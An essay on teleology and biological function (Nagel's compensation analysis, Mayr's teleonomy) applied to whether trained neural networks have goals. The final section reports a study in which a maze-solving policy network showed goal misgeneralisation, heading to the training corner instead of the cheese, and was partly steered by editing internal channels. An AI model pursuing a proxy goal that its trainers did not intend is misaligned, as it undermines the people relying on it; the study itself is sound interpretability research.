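# Teleology and biological function as models for goal-directedness in artificial systems

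## Functions, goals and the systems in question

Teleology is the explanation of a thing or process by the end it serves. Biologists often explain things this way, saying that the heart is for pumping blood, that gazelles leap stiff-legged in front of a predator to show that they have seen it, and that bacteria swim in search of oxygen. According to Allen, Bekoff and Lauder, in *Nature's Purposes*, biology is the only natural science in which such statements are acceptable.

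Since the 1970s, philosophers of biology have developed several rival accounts of what makes statements about biological function true. A similar question now arises for artificial neural networks, because their builders set up a training process instead of writing the resulting behaviour by hand. People talk about what one part of a network is for and what a trained program is trying to do. Whether such talk is literally true or only a manner of speaking depends on what functions and goals are.

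### Function and goal

A function is what a part or trait is for, as opposed to whatever else it happens to do. The function of the kidney is to extract waste from the blood. Goal-directedness belongs to a whole system whose behaviour tends toward some end state or outcome. A thirsty animal walks to a waterhole, goes round a fallen tree that blocks the path, and tries a second waterhole if the first is dry. The animal's goal is to get water, while its kidney has a function but no goal. The same distinction applies to machines. Tugby, in *Teleology*, treats a thermostat as arguably a goal-directed system, and the strip of two metals inside it as a part whose function is to gauge the temperature.

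A thing can have a function without having a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a stag's antlers. It makes sense to ask what they are for, but not what they are aiming at. Any sort of trait may have a function, but only behaviours, processes and whole organisms can have goals. Okasha also notes that a behaviour's goal can be restated as the organism's goal. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate, then that is also the swallow's goal in flying south. Functions cannot always be restated this way. Haemoglobin's function is to carry oxygen, but the animal does not set out to carry oxygen.

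A behaviour can have both a function and a goal, and the two often coincide. Saying that attracting mates is the function of a bird's dance is very nearly saying that it is the dance's goal. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright argued that the two can also differ, using the example of freshwater plankton, which change their depth during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that this movement keeps the light around the plankton roughly constant, so constant light is the goal. Wright thought the function was a constant supply of oxygen. Okasha doubts the biology (the benefit is more likely escape from predators) but accepts that an organism may steer by one thing and benefit from another that merely accompanies it. He is less persuaded that function and goal differ when the benefit results from reaching the goal. Reaching the goal is then useful too, and which effect to call "the"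 function is partly a matter of convention.

The point where a process stops is not always its goal, as the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr insisted. A rainstorm ends when the rain stops, but it was not directed at stopping. By contrast, Mayr's *The Idea of Teleology* (1992) treats the adult as the goal of the fertilised egg's development.

Philosophers disagree about whether functions depend on goals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Ernest Nagel held that a part has a function only relative to a goal state of the larger system. Tugby, as well as Dong and Piccinini in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, defend the related view that a part's function is its contribution to a goal. The best-known alternatives define function by past selection or present causal role, and rely little on goals. If functions are contributions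 to goals, then no part of a neural network has a function unless the network itself, or a larger system that includes its users, has a goal. But a network could have many parts with functions and still pursue no goal if functions do not depend on goals.

### Three tests for an account of function

Garson (2016), in *What Is a Theory of Function Supposed to Do?*, sets out three traditional requirements for such a theory. One is that it should make sense of functions as explanations, particularly of why a trait is there. Garson's *Function and Teleology* gives the example of myelin, the fatty sheath round many nerve fibres. To say that myelin has the function of helping the fibres conduct signals efficiently is, roughly, to say why they have a sheath.

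An account of function should also distinguish functions from lucky accidents. Noses hold up spectacles, but that is not what noses are for. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. An effect can be useful without being a function. Garson considers a patient whose heart sounds alert a doctor to a dangerous condition. The sounds save the patient's life and so help explain why that heart is still there, yet few people would conclude that the heart had acquired the function of making sounds. Some biologists prefer not to make this distinction. In 1965 the morphologists Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert proposed counting as functions all the physical and chemical properties that a feature has because of its form. That definition is workable for someone studying fossils, but it makes the heart's thumping a function just as much as its pumping.

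The remaining requirement is to allow for malfunction, the failure of a part to do what it is for. In glomerulonephritis the kidney's filters swell and work badly, but filtering is still the kidney's function. A statement of function therefore has to set a standard that the part can fall short of, not just report what the part does. Tugby adds that malfunction must be distinct from lack of function, since a kidney that fails to filter blood is malfunctioning but a rib that fails to do so is not. The manufacturer's intention sets the standard for a camera, but biology has no manufacturer, so the standard has to come from somewhere else.

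These requirements have become canonical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), though not everyone accepts all of them. Robert Cummins, who explains functions by what parts now contribute to the capacities of the systems containing them, rejects the requirement about malfunction. On his view, a heart that leaks too much to keep its owner alive, because of a hole in its dividing wall, lacks the function of circulating the blood rather than failing at it. He also holds that functions explain how the larger system does what it does, not why a part is there. An account can therefore fail a requirement without being refuted outright, since its defenders may answer that biology never needed the distinction.

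### Mayr's four worries

Many biologists have distrusted teleology, and Mayr gave four reasons why. First, it seems to invoke vital forces. Vitalists such as Henri Bergson and Hans Driesch believed that living things contain a special principle beyond physics and chemistry, and they used it to explain why organisms develop and act toward ends. Second, teleology seems to require backward causation, in which a later effect brings about an earlier cause. An embryo's heart develops before there is blood for it to pump, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) points out, so the pumping cannot have helped to cause that heart. Third, teleology seems incompatible with mechanistic explanation, which works from earlier physical causes to later effects. Fourth, it seems to treat mindless things such as kidneys as if they acted on thoughts of a goal, the way a person who exercises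 for the sake of health acts on a thought of being healthy.

The worries overlap. In *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, Allen and Bekoff observe that if teleology required backward causation, that alone would put it in conflict with mechanism. They think vitalism no longer concerns most biologists, and they add a fifth worry, that nobody can test teleological claims.

Tugby answers the charge of backward causation by pointing out that a knife has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. Because the statement of function is true without any future cutting, it does not require future cutting to cause the knife. This is correct, but it does not explain why there are knives or hearts. Allen and colleagues, in discussing Wright, give a fuller answer by distinguishing a particular heart from hearts as a type. A heart's own pumping cannot explain why that heart exists,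 but the pumping of ancestors' hearts can help to explain why animals have hearts now. The theory of selected-effect functions builds on this idea. Mayr relied on a different answer, that an internal program exists before the process it guides, and he called such processes teleonomic.

He thought that teleological language survives the objections if it is used with care. He avoided the words "purpose" and "intention" for animals and plants, and kept "goal-directed" as a plain description. The same care is useful with neural networks, where the worry about minds is the pressing one because people readily attribute wants to computers, though not a vital force.

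### Natural selection

The appeal to ancestral hearts rests on natural selection, the process by which Darwin explained how organisms come to fit their circumstances without a designer. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced it to three conditions:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differences in reproduction: the variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
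- Inheritance: these differences in fitness pass from parents to offspring, so that parents who leave many descendants tend to have offspring who do the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* uses swift deer, a standard illustration of natural selection. Other things being equal, swifter deer leave more offspring, the offspring tend to be swift too, and the average speed of the population rises over the generations. The rise stops if any one condition fails. If all the deer were equally fast, selection would have no differences in speed to act on. If slow deer bred as successfully as fast ones, only chance would change the average. If speed came entirely from good feeding in youth, deer would not pass it on to their offspring.

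None of the conditions refers to a purpose, a future state or genes, and Lewontin took the scheme to apply at every level of biological organisation. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, judges Lewontin's summary of the theory to be perhaps the most commonly cited, but offers two reformulations of it. The conditions are worded so generally that one can ask whether a process outside biology satisfies them.

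### How a neural network is trained

A neural network turns an input, coded as numbers, into an output. It does this by multiplying the numbers by adjustable coefficients called weights, adding up the results, passing the sums through a simple non-linear operation, and repeating the procedure through many layers. The weights usually start at random values, and the outputs are then worthless. The builders choose the layout of the network, the data and a training objective, which is the quantity they want training to improve. They do not choose the weights themselves, of which a large language model has billions. Gradient descent finds those, by repeating one small change a great many times:

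θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ (theta) is the full list of weights. L(θ) is the loss, a single number for how badly the network does on the training examples with those weights. ∇L(θ) is the gradient, a list with one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. The learning rate η (eta) is a small positive number that scales the step, and the arrow means the new values replace the old. The gradient points in the direction the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights the opposite way.

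A toy case with a single weight shows the arithmetic. Let the loss be L(θ) = (θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3 and has the gradient 2(θ − 3). Start at θ = 0 with η = 0.1. The gradient is −6, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss drops from 9 to 5.76. The next step takes the weight to 1.08 and the loss to about 3.69. Each step depends only on the slope at the current point, not on where the minimum lies. For any smooth loss and a small enough step,

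L(θ − η∇L(θ)) ≈ L(θ) − η‖∇L(θ)‖²

where ‖∇L(θ)‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the gradient. The loss therefore falls unless the gradient is zero. In practice engineers estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time, which makes individual steps noisy, and they mostly use refinements of the basic rule.

Developers of language models usually train in stages that differ in the objective or the data. In next-token pretraining the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Supervised fine-tuning generally keeps this loss and changes the text, to examples of the behaviour the developers want, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning the network produces outputs of its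 own, and a person, another model or a checking program gives each one a reward. The simplest version of the update is

θ ← θ + ηR∇log π_θ(a|s)

where R is the reward and π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the network, with weights θ, takes action a on input s. These probabilities make up its policy, the mapping from inputs to actions. Actions that earn a high reward become more likely in similar situations. The sign is now a plus because training is raising a reward and not lowering a loss.

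Once training stops, the weights normally stay fixed, and the network computes its outputs without using the loss or the reward. A trained network is therefore somewhat like the embryo's heart. Its weights were in place before it answered its first user, so its usefulness to that user cannot explain them, though its performance during training might. Like a camera, it has makers, but they did not design its individual parts. Philosophers disagree about what must be true of a trained system for it to have a function or a goal. Some would look at how it behaves, others at an internal program, a history of selection or the way it is organised now.

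## Goal-directedness as a pattern of compensation: Nagel's analysis

Ernest Nagel analysed goal-directedness in terms of behaviour, counting a system as goal-directed if it compensates for disturbances so that it still reaches, or keeps, a certain state. He set out the analysis in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and defended a revised version in *Teleology Revisited* (1977). R. B. Braithwaite had argued in 1953 that goal-directed behaviour reaches the same end under many different conditions. In 1950 G. Sommerhoff had looked for what makes any system goal-directed, whether a person, an organism without intentions or a machine. Nagel took from him the requirement that the controlling variables be independent.

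Nagel rejected the view that having a goal requires an intention. He counted a tadpole's growth into a frog as goal-directed and, as Okasha reports, saw no useful resemblance between the tadpole's genetic material and a desire.

### Disturbance and compensation

The analysis starts with a system S in an environment E, and a state G that S is in or can reach. A, B and C are the parts of S that affect whether G occurs, and the variables Ax, By and Cz give their states at a particular moment. Suppose S is in G and one variable changes. Nagel calls this change a primary variation if it would take S out of G with the other variables held fixed. S is goal-directed toward G if, when a primary variation occurs, the other variables change in ways that keep S in G or return it to G. A further variable, Fw, can stand for disturbances from the environment.

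Nagel's example is the water content of the blood, which in mammals stays near 90 per cent. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes a simplified version in which the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. In an invented example, the blood might contain 90 units of water and 10 units of everything else, with the kidneys normally removing 5 units of water an hour and the muscles releasing 5.

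| Event | Water just afterwards | Kidneys remove | Muscles release | Water an hour later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 (90%) | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| A drink adds 10 units | 100 (90.9%) | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Sweating removes 10 units | 80 (88.9%) | 0 | 10 | 90 |

If the kidneys and muscles had both kept to 5 units an hour, the water would have stayed at 100 or 80. The drink and the sweating are therefore primary variations, and the changed rates are the compensation. This compensation has limits. If the kidneys can remove no more than 10 units an hour and drinking adds 20, the water rises by at least 10 units every hour. Nagel accepted that goal-directedness comes in degrees, because some systems can compensate for a wider range of disturbances than others.

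The example shows both traditional signs of a goal, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is returning to a path toward the goal after a disturbance, as the blood does after the drink. Plasticity is reaching the goal from different starting points or by different routes, as the blood does when it gets back to 90 from above or below. An observer can test for both by disturbing a system and watching what it does, without knowing how it works inside. Tugby points out that this matters to anyone who defines functions by goals, because the definition would be circular if people had to know the functions of the parts before they could identify the goal.

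Nagel analyzes goal-directedness without referring to purposes. He thought that teleological and mechanistic explanations differ mainly in emphasis, since the former draw attention to the end point of a process and the latter to the conditions that produce it.

### The ball in the bowl

A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a flick, whichever side it rolls up. A pendulum comes to rest again after a gust of wind. Both are persistent and plastic, but Nagel did not want to call them goal-directed. If they were, almost every process that restores an equilibrium would be too, and the term would no longer distinguish anything.

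He therefore added the independence condition, which he also called orthogonality. Within certain limits, any value of one controlling variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The ball fails this condition because its displacement determines the force pushing it back. For a small displacement x from the bottom of the bowl, that force is about −kx, where k depends on the ball's weight and the bowl's curve. If k is 2, the force at a displacement of 3 must be about −6. By contrast, the laws of nature allow a kidney to remove water at any rate, whatever the water content of the blood. The rate follows the content only because of how the body is organised.

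Nagel also used the example of the Watt governor, a regulator whose spinning arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the engine's steam supply. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms.

It is hard to say exactly which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries several readings, and each lets in a pendulum or shuts out a real case:

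- If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band passes, because the temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity.
- If there must be two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet passes.
- If the two restoring forces must also be coordinated, the blood fails, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the water content and not to each other.
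- If the restoring forces must be independent of the disturbing ones, nearly all goal-directed systems fail, since their responses have to match the disturbances.

Nagel's 1977 version deals with the last problem by setting aside any match that the system itself brings about, as the governor does. Bedau answers that the bowl does this too, since if it were smashed, the ball's displacement would no longer produce a force toward the centre. The objection is good because in both cases the match depends on general laws together with a particular structure. A defender of Nagel could say that the governor has a separate part that responds to the engine's speed, while no part of the bowl responds to the ball. But that is a different condition, negative feedback, in which a system's output returns as an input that restrains further output. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had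 defined purposeful behaviour by feedback in 1943. Tugby thinks the two conditions complement each other, with feedback as one mechanism that satisfies Nagel's more abstract requirement.

Adding complexity does not solve the problem either. Bedau imagines a pendulum on a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. He thinks what is missing is value. If the same ball and bowl were inside an animal as an organ of balance, they would have a function and be part of a goal-directed system, because the ball's return would now be beneficial, even though the physics would be the same. Bedau considers value necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness, and he allows that an intended benefit may be enough to meet this condition. His proposal explains the examples well, but under it we cannot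 identify goals, as Nagel hoped to, without deciding what can be better or worse off.

### Counting the ball in

Another response is to accept that the ball is goal-directed, but only to a very low degree. Tugby considers this reasonable, since Nagel allowed that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing to count a magnetic compass as goal-directed.

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock have developed a general theory along these lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a thing behaves in a goal-directed way because it is inside a larger structure, or field, which directs its activity without fully determining it. In an embryo, for example, a gradient of gene expression directs the cells. A cell that ends up slightly out of place is still inside the gradient, which can keep directing it. The cell's persistence therefore comes from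 outside it, and the cell does not need to represent where it is going.

García-Valdecasas objected in 2025 that McShea and Babcock's theory is too permissive to make sense of teleology in biology. The bowl illustrates his worry, since it is also a larger structure that directs what is inside it. However, McShea and Babcock want their theory to cover non-biological cases too. To show that they are wrong, a critic needs a reason to think that organisms differ in kind from the ball. The independence condition fails, so the critic still has to find one.

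### Failed, missing and multiple goals

An analysis based on compensation works best when the system succeeds, but systems that fail can also have goals. A homing missile that chases a decoy still has the goal of hitting its target. Scientists may search for an element that does not exist, so nothing they do could reach the goal. This case is especially hard for a feedback account, because a nonexistent target cannot send back a signal.

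The obvious repair is to include what the system would have done in other circumstances. Israel Scheffler's example is a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door. The dog may have the goal of getting out even if nobody ever opens the door, because it would leave if the door opened. Lowell Nissen replied that the dog might feel freezing air outside and decide to stay. Adding "provided that its goal did not change" makes the analysis circular. Adding "in ideal conditions" may only hide the circularity, since one has to know the goal to know which conditions are ideal. Tugby also asks what makes it true that the dog would leave if the door opened. If the answer is that the dog wants to leave, then the goal explains the pattern of behaviour rather than the reverse. Nissen's objection is weaker against a thermostat, because a thermostat cannot change its mind.

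Frederick Adams proposed a different repair, in which an internal representation fixes the goal. A thermostat's dial might represent 20 degrees even if the heating never gets the room that warm. This allows a system to have a goal it never reaches, but it requires an explanation of how a dial can represent something without a person to read it. If representation depends on goals or minds, Nagel's attempt to explain goal-directedness without them has failed. Tugby concludes that neither repair works as it stands, and he argues instead that some systems have real powers directed at ends.

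A system may also seem to have several goals at once. Christopher Boorse, who defined functions in terms of goals, noted that by eating insects, a bird helps itself, its species and its genes survive, and also helps keep the insect population in balance. Experiments can sometimes distinguish these possible goals, as the artificial light did with Wright's plankton. But if two outcomes occur together under every possible disturbance, compensation gives no reason to call one the goal and the other a by-product.

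Faulty systems are also a problem for Nagel's analysis. Bedau points out that a defective system may be persistent and plastic with respect to the wrong state. If a broken thermostat reliably holds a room at 35 degrees, then its goal is 35 degrees on Nagel's analysis, and only someone who already knows what the thermostat is for can tell that it is faulty.

### Functions as contributions to goals

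Nagel held that a part's function is relative to a goal of the larger system, and he thought that statements about function could be reworded without mentioning function. Allen and colleagues give his example of chlorophyll, whose function is to enable plants to photosynthesize. Nagel restates this as the claim that a plant with water, carbon dioxide and sunlight makes starch only if it contains chlorophyll. This explains what chlorophyll does in the plant, but not how it came to be there.

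Boorse gave a more detailed version in 1976, in which a thing performs a function at a given time if what it is then doing contributes causally to a goal of the system. A pocketbook that stops a bullet performs a function for the soldier carrying it, but stopping bullets is not the function of pocketbooks, because they do not do it regularly. Requiring a contribution to a goal excludes many mere effects. The Moon causes the tides, but this serves no goal of any system, so causing them is not the Moon's function.

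For organisms, Boorse took the ultimate goals to be survival and reproduction. A part's normal function is the contribution to these goals that is statistically typical for parts of its type, within a given species, sex and age group. This definition allows for malfunction, because a diseased heart that fails to pump still belongs to a type whose members typically pump. A wooden spoon belongs to no such type, so its failure to pump is not a malfunction. One objection is that if an epidemic stopped most hearts, not pumping would become typical. Boorse answered that the comparison should cover a longer period, so that seeing would still be a function of the eye if the Earth went dark for two days. He did not specify the period, and estimates drawn from his work range from two lifetimes to a thousand years. He also accepted that noses would acquire the function of supporting spectacles if enough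 people wore them, although other philosophers want to exclude lucky accidents of this kind.

Tugby revived the approach in 2024, arguing that it can include selected functions as past contributions to survival. Dong and Piccinini change it more. They drop the requirement that the system be goal-directed in a sense like Nagel's, and define functions as regular contributions to survival, development, reproduction or helping others. On their account, a new mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar has a function immediately. The drawback is that the account lists goals instead of analyzing what a goal is. They justify the list by what populations of organisms must do to continue existing. That reasoning does not apply to a neural network, whose stored weights persist even if it does nothing. The account also covers tools, however, so the network's parts could still have functions by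 serving its users' goals.

### A policy pushed off course

Nagel's analysis applies directly to a trained policy. Suppose a policy moves a robot along a row of numbered squares. Its inputs are the positions of the robot and the target, and at each step it moves the robot one square toward the target. The robot starts at square 0 and the target is at square 10. After four moves, someone pushes the robot back from square 4 to square 1. The policy then moves the robot nine squares to the right, and it reaches the target.

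A second policy takes only the number of moves so far as input. It moves right ten times and stops. Without the push, the two policies behave identically. After the push, the second makes its remaining six moves and leaves the robot on square 7. The first policy is persistent, and it is also plastic because it would move left from square 15, whereas the second has neither property.

The first policy also meets the independence condition in the sense Nagel explained with the governor. Neither physics nor the software rules out moving left from square 1, and a network with random weights might well do so. Only the trained weights match the move to the position. Bedau's smashed bowl is still a problem for the condition itself, but the policy also has negative feedback, because the result of each move becomes part of the next input.

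This verdict depends on what the policy does, or would do, under a range of disturbances, not on the reward used in training or what the developers wanted. Rosenblueth and Wiener made the same point about machines in general, noting that a weapon might persistently pursue targets its designer never intended. The verdict also holds only for disturbances the policy can compensate for. A robot that recovers from a push but stops permanently at an unfamiliar wall is less goal-directed than one that also goes round the wall.

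Bedau's value condition would complicate the verdict. If people benefit from the robot's arrival, the robot is at least part of a goal-directed system that includes them. To have a goal for its own benefit, the robot would need interests of its own.

### Weights pushed off a minimum

Training also compensates for disturbances. Take the earlier loss L(θ) = (θ − 3)² with a learning rate of 0.1, and suppose that training has settled at θ = 3. Push the weight to 4 and let training continue. The next values are 3.8 and 3.64, and after ten steps the weight is about 3.11. If d is the distance θ − 3, each step gives

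d ← d − 0.2d = 0.8d

The correction, −0.2d, has the same form as the force −kx on the ball. The distance from the minimum completely determines the correction, so a system with only a weight and a loss curve fails the independence condition, as the ball does.

But a weight moves down the loss curve only because a computer calculates the gradient and subtracts it. Without the line of code that does this, the weight would stay at 4, and with the sign reversed, it would move further away. If the system includes this machinery, training meets the condition in the same way as an engine with its governor. Training also uses negative feedback, since it measures the slope at the current weights and uses the result to change them. Whether training counts as goal-directed therefore depends on where we draw the boundary of the system.

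Training restores a low loss rather than a particular set of weights. Let L(θ₁, θ₂) = (θ₁ + θ₂ − 3)², and suppose training settles at (1, 2), where the loss is zero. If we then move the weights to (2, 2), training lowers both equally and ends at (1.5, 1.5). If we instead move them to (2, 1), training leaves them there, because the loss is still zero. With a more complicated loss, a large enough change to the weights can lead training to a different minimum where the loss is higher. On Nagel's analysis, the goal is therefore a locally low loss, which training reaches only from a limited range of weights.

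Once training stops, nothing restores the weights if they are disturbed, although when one component is disabled, others sometimes partly compensate while the network runs. Nothing maintains low loss any longer. The robot's policy still compensates for disturbances, but its corrections bring the robot to the target rather than keep the loss low.

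## Goals as the working of a program: Mayr's teleonomy

Nagel identified goals by what a system does when something disturbs it. Ernst Mayr thought this left out the cause of the behaviour, which he believed was a program. He called processes with such a cause "teleonomic", a word he took from another biologist, who had used it differently.

### From Pittendrigh to Mayr

Colin Pittendrigh, who studied daily rhythms in animals, introduced the term in 1958 in a chapter on adaptation. He complained that biologists would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them, because they feared this would make the egg-laying a cause of the turtle's walk up the beach. Pittendrigh thought they could describe the walk as directed at an end without making any claim about its cause, and he offered the word "teleonomic" for such descriptions. According to the Stanford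 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's work on feedback inspired him. Hennig (2011) points out in *Teleonomy* that the psychologist Floyd Allport had already used the word in 1937, to describe what people habitually try to do without treating their character traits as causes.

Mayr adopted the term "teleonomic" in 1961 and restricted it to systems that operate on the basis of a program. In *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis*, Mayr (1974) applied it to processes instead, defining a teleonomic process as one that owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program. He kept this definition in his 1988 book *Toward a New Philosophy of Biology*. *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (Junger, 1993) reproduced the main passages from that book.

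Mayr's definition refers to causes, which Pittendrigh had wanted to leave out. Other biologists used "teleonomy" differently. George Williams used it for the study of adaptation, and Jacques Monod used it for the "project" of passing on what is characteristic of their species, which he thought all living things have. Mayr complained that Monod was just using it as another word for adaptation.

### Stones, birds and stored torpedoes

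Mayr called a process teleomatic if it reaches its end state just by following physical laws, as when a stone dropped into a well stops at the bottom or red-hot iron cools to the temperature of its surroundings. He called migration, courtship, the search for food and the growth of an embryo teleonomic because a program guides them. The ball in the bowl, a difficult case for Nagel, seems easy for Mayr. It rolls back under gravity with no program guiding it, so its return is teleomatic.

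Adapted features such as the shape of a wing belong in neither group, because they are not processes. For the same reason, Mayr held that a torpedo in storage is not pursuing anything, though it may behave teleonomically on its way to a ship. He suggested describing such things as having functional properties and keeping "goal-directed" for activities. Evolution is a process, but he denied that it is teleonomic, because natural selection depends on present success and never on a future goal.

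Mayr also rejected the idea that feedback makes behaviour goal-directed. In the passages that Junger collected, he argues that feedback only makes the pursuit of a goal more precise. The person who sets the thermostat determines the temperature of the house, and the naval officer who fires the torpedo determines which ship it will chase. He thought that an organism's program determines its goals.

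### Closed and open programs

Hennig quotes Mayr's definition of a program as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it toward a given end. Mayr distinguished two types. A closed program is complete in the animal's DNA, and Mayr thought most insect instincts were of this type. An open program can incorporate information that the animal acquires during its life. A newly hatched gosling, for example, inherits a tendency to follow something, but its early experience determines what it follows. This is normally its mother, though the zoologist Konrad Lorenz got goslings to follow him. An animal takes in some kinds of information more readily than others, so Mayr did not think an open program was a blank slate.

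In both cases, the program is a material thing that exists before the behaviour it controls, which is how Mayr avoided backward causation. The program that causes a bird to fly south, for example, exists before the bird leaves.

That answer is sound, but it applies equally to the stone, whose position above the well also exists before its fall. A program must therefore do more than exist before its result. Mayr also required that the program "foresees" the end point. He did not mean that DNA thinks about the future, so the program must in some sense specify the end it leads to, and his account depends on what that sense is.

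### Dice, clocks and thermostats

Mayr defined programs broadly so that the definition would cover machines as well as organisms. He suggested that perhaps the simplest program is the weight in a loaded die, which makes the die likely to land on a certain number. A clock has a program that makes it strike on the hour.

The loaded die creates a problem for Mayr. It falls and rolls under the same laws as any other object, and only its construction makes one result more likely. But the same is true of a bowl that a potter shapes so that marbles collect in the middle. If the die's weight is a program, the bowl's shape seems to be one too. Mayr also held that a program's origin does not matter, so a natural hollow of the same shape would qualify. A marble rolling to the bottom of either one would then be teleonomic.

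If someone moves a clock's hands, it strikes at the wrong time and does not correct the mistake. Yet Mayr also wrote that a teleonomic program always controls a process that has to allow for disturbances. An ordinary clock fails this condition if he meant it as a requirement. If he did not, a process can be teleonomic without the persistence that Nagel looked for. The earlier policy that moves a robot ten squares to the right and stops would then be teleonomic, even though a push leaves the robot short of its target.

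A thermostat passes both tests, since its setting is prearranged information and it corrects for disturbances. Mayr's remark that the person determines the temperature seems to count against the thermostat. But the remark is hard to reconcile with his view that a program can come from gradual selection, a single lucky mutation or an individual's learning, and that its origin doesn't affect whether a process is teleonomic. By the same reasoning, it should not matter that a person turned the dial.

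Mayr set origins aside because he thought biologists could study how a program works without knowing where it came from. He distinguished proximate causes, which operate within an organism's lifetime, from ultimate causes, which lie in its evolutionary past. A bird's program is a proximate cause of its migration, and natural selection is the ultimate cause of the program.

Hennig makes two objections to the classification itself. One is that teleomatic and teleonomic processes overlap. Mayr says that external forces regulate teleomatic processes, but the genes that regulate a bone's growth are outside the process of growth, even if they are inside the bone. Nagel had raised a similar point in 1977. Hennig's other objection is that Mayr builds an explanation into the definition. If biologists found that no program controls migration, they would have to stop calling it teleonomic, even though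 the birds would still fly south and correct their course as before. Hennig compares a natural heart with an artificial one, which has the same function for a different reason. Similarly, two processes might be directed at goals in the same way but for different reasons.

This second objection is a good reason to keep Pittendrigh's descriptive use of the word. But Mayr's question about causes is still worth asking, because two systems that have behaved alike in every test so far may have different internal causes and behave differently in the next.

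### Is there a program in the genome?

Mayr's main example of a program was the DNA of a fertilised egg. François Jacob and Monod, who discovered how bacteria switch genes on and off, also wrote in 1961 that the genome contains a program for making proteins and the means of controlling it. The well-established part of this picture is that a gene's sequence specifies the order of the amino acids in a protein, with three DNA letters for each amino acid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* counts this among the least problematic uses of informational language in biology, and treats the idea that development executes a stored program as going far beyond it. A gene may specify a protein that a wing needs, but no stretch of DNA lists the steps for building a wing.

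Supporters of developmental systems theory, including Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray, deny that genes have a special role as the program. In many species of turtle, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female, so an experimenter who keeps the genes the same and changes the temperature can predict the sex. If genes contain information about an animal's traits because the traits vary with them, then nest temperature contains such information too. A defender of genetic programs needs a stricter notion of information that applies to genes but not to nest temperature. The genetic code for amino acids fits a stricter notion, but it only specifies the makeup of proteins, not the traits that develop from them.

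The historian and philosopher of science Evelyn Fox Keller found a further ambiguity in descriptions of the genetic program. Genes both control and are controlled, since a cell uses the products of some genes to switch others on and off. So it is unclear whether the genome runs the program or is more like data that the cell uses. Keller suggested speaking of a developmental program spread through the whole fertilised egg.

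Mayr could accept her suggestion, because his definition does not require a program to consist of DNA. But the claim that a program causes development would then be close to the claim that the organisation of the egg causes it. That claim is true, but it no longer identifies a stored description of the goal.

Biologists had used the term "teleonomy" to talk about ends without sounding like vitalists. It became less common after the 1970s, partly because philosophers had argued that explanations by past selection are both causal and teleological, which let biologists ask what a trait is for without a special word. The term still refers to goal-directed activity, but there is no agreement about which activities it covers.

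### Weights as a stored cause

The weights of a trained neural network fit several parts of Mayr's definition better than the genome does. They are a stored set of numbers, they exist before the network acts, and together with the input they determine its output probabilities. Engineers can copy them to another computer and get nearly the same behaviour. Mayr thought a program's origin irrelevant, so it makes no difference that the weights came from gradient descent rather than natural selection. With its weights fixed, a network resembles a closed program, although a network with memory can also take in information as it runs.

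The weights need not encode a goal. Suppose a robot can stand on any square from 0 to 20 and always ends up on square 10. One possible controller stores the number 10 and moves the robot in whichever direction brings its position closer to that number. Another uses a table that lists "right" for squares 0 to 9, "stop" for square 10 and "left" for squares 11 to 20. The two controllers behave identically, and on Nagel's analysis they have the same goal.

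To send the first robot to square 14, an engineer changes one stored number, and the robot then reaches 14 from every starting square. Doing the same with the table means changing the five entries for squares 10 to 14. If the engineer changed only the entry for 14 to "stop", robots that start at 14 or beyond would stop there, but the rest would still go to 10. The first controller has an encoded goal because it stores the end point separately and uses it to work out each move. The table has only a disposition to reach square 10. It still counts as a program if a loaded die does, but it does not encode its end point in any stronger sense.

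This difference can't be seen from outside unless someone alters the controllers. To find out which kind a neural network resembles, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether its behaviour shifts to a new goal.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried this on a network that moves a simulated mouse through mazes. Earlier researchers had trained the network by rewarding it when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which they always placed within a 5-by-5 block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. This is a standard example of goal misgeneralisation.

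The network passes a picture of the maze through a series of layers. One of the middle layers has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels whose values were high near the cheese. When they raised the value at another position in one of these channels, without changing the picture or the weights, the mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze, although there was no cheese there. The control was only partial, and some places were harder to send the mouse to than others.

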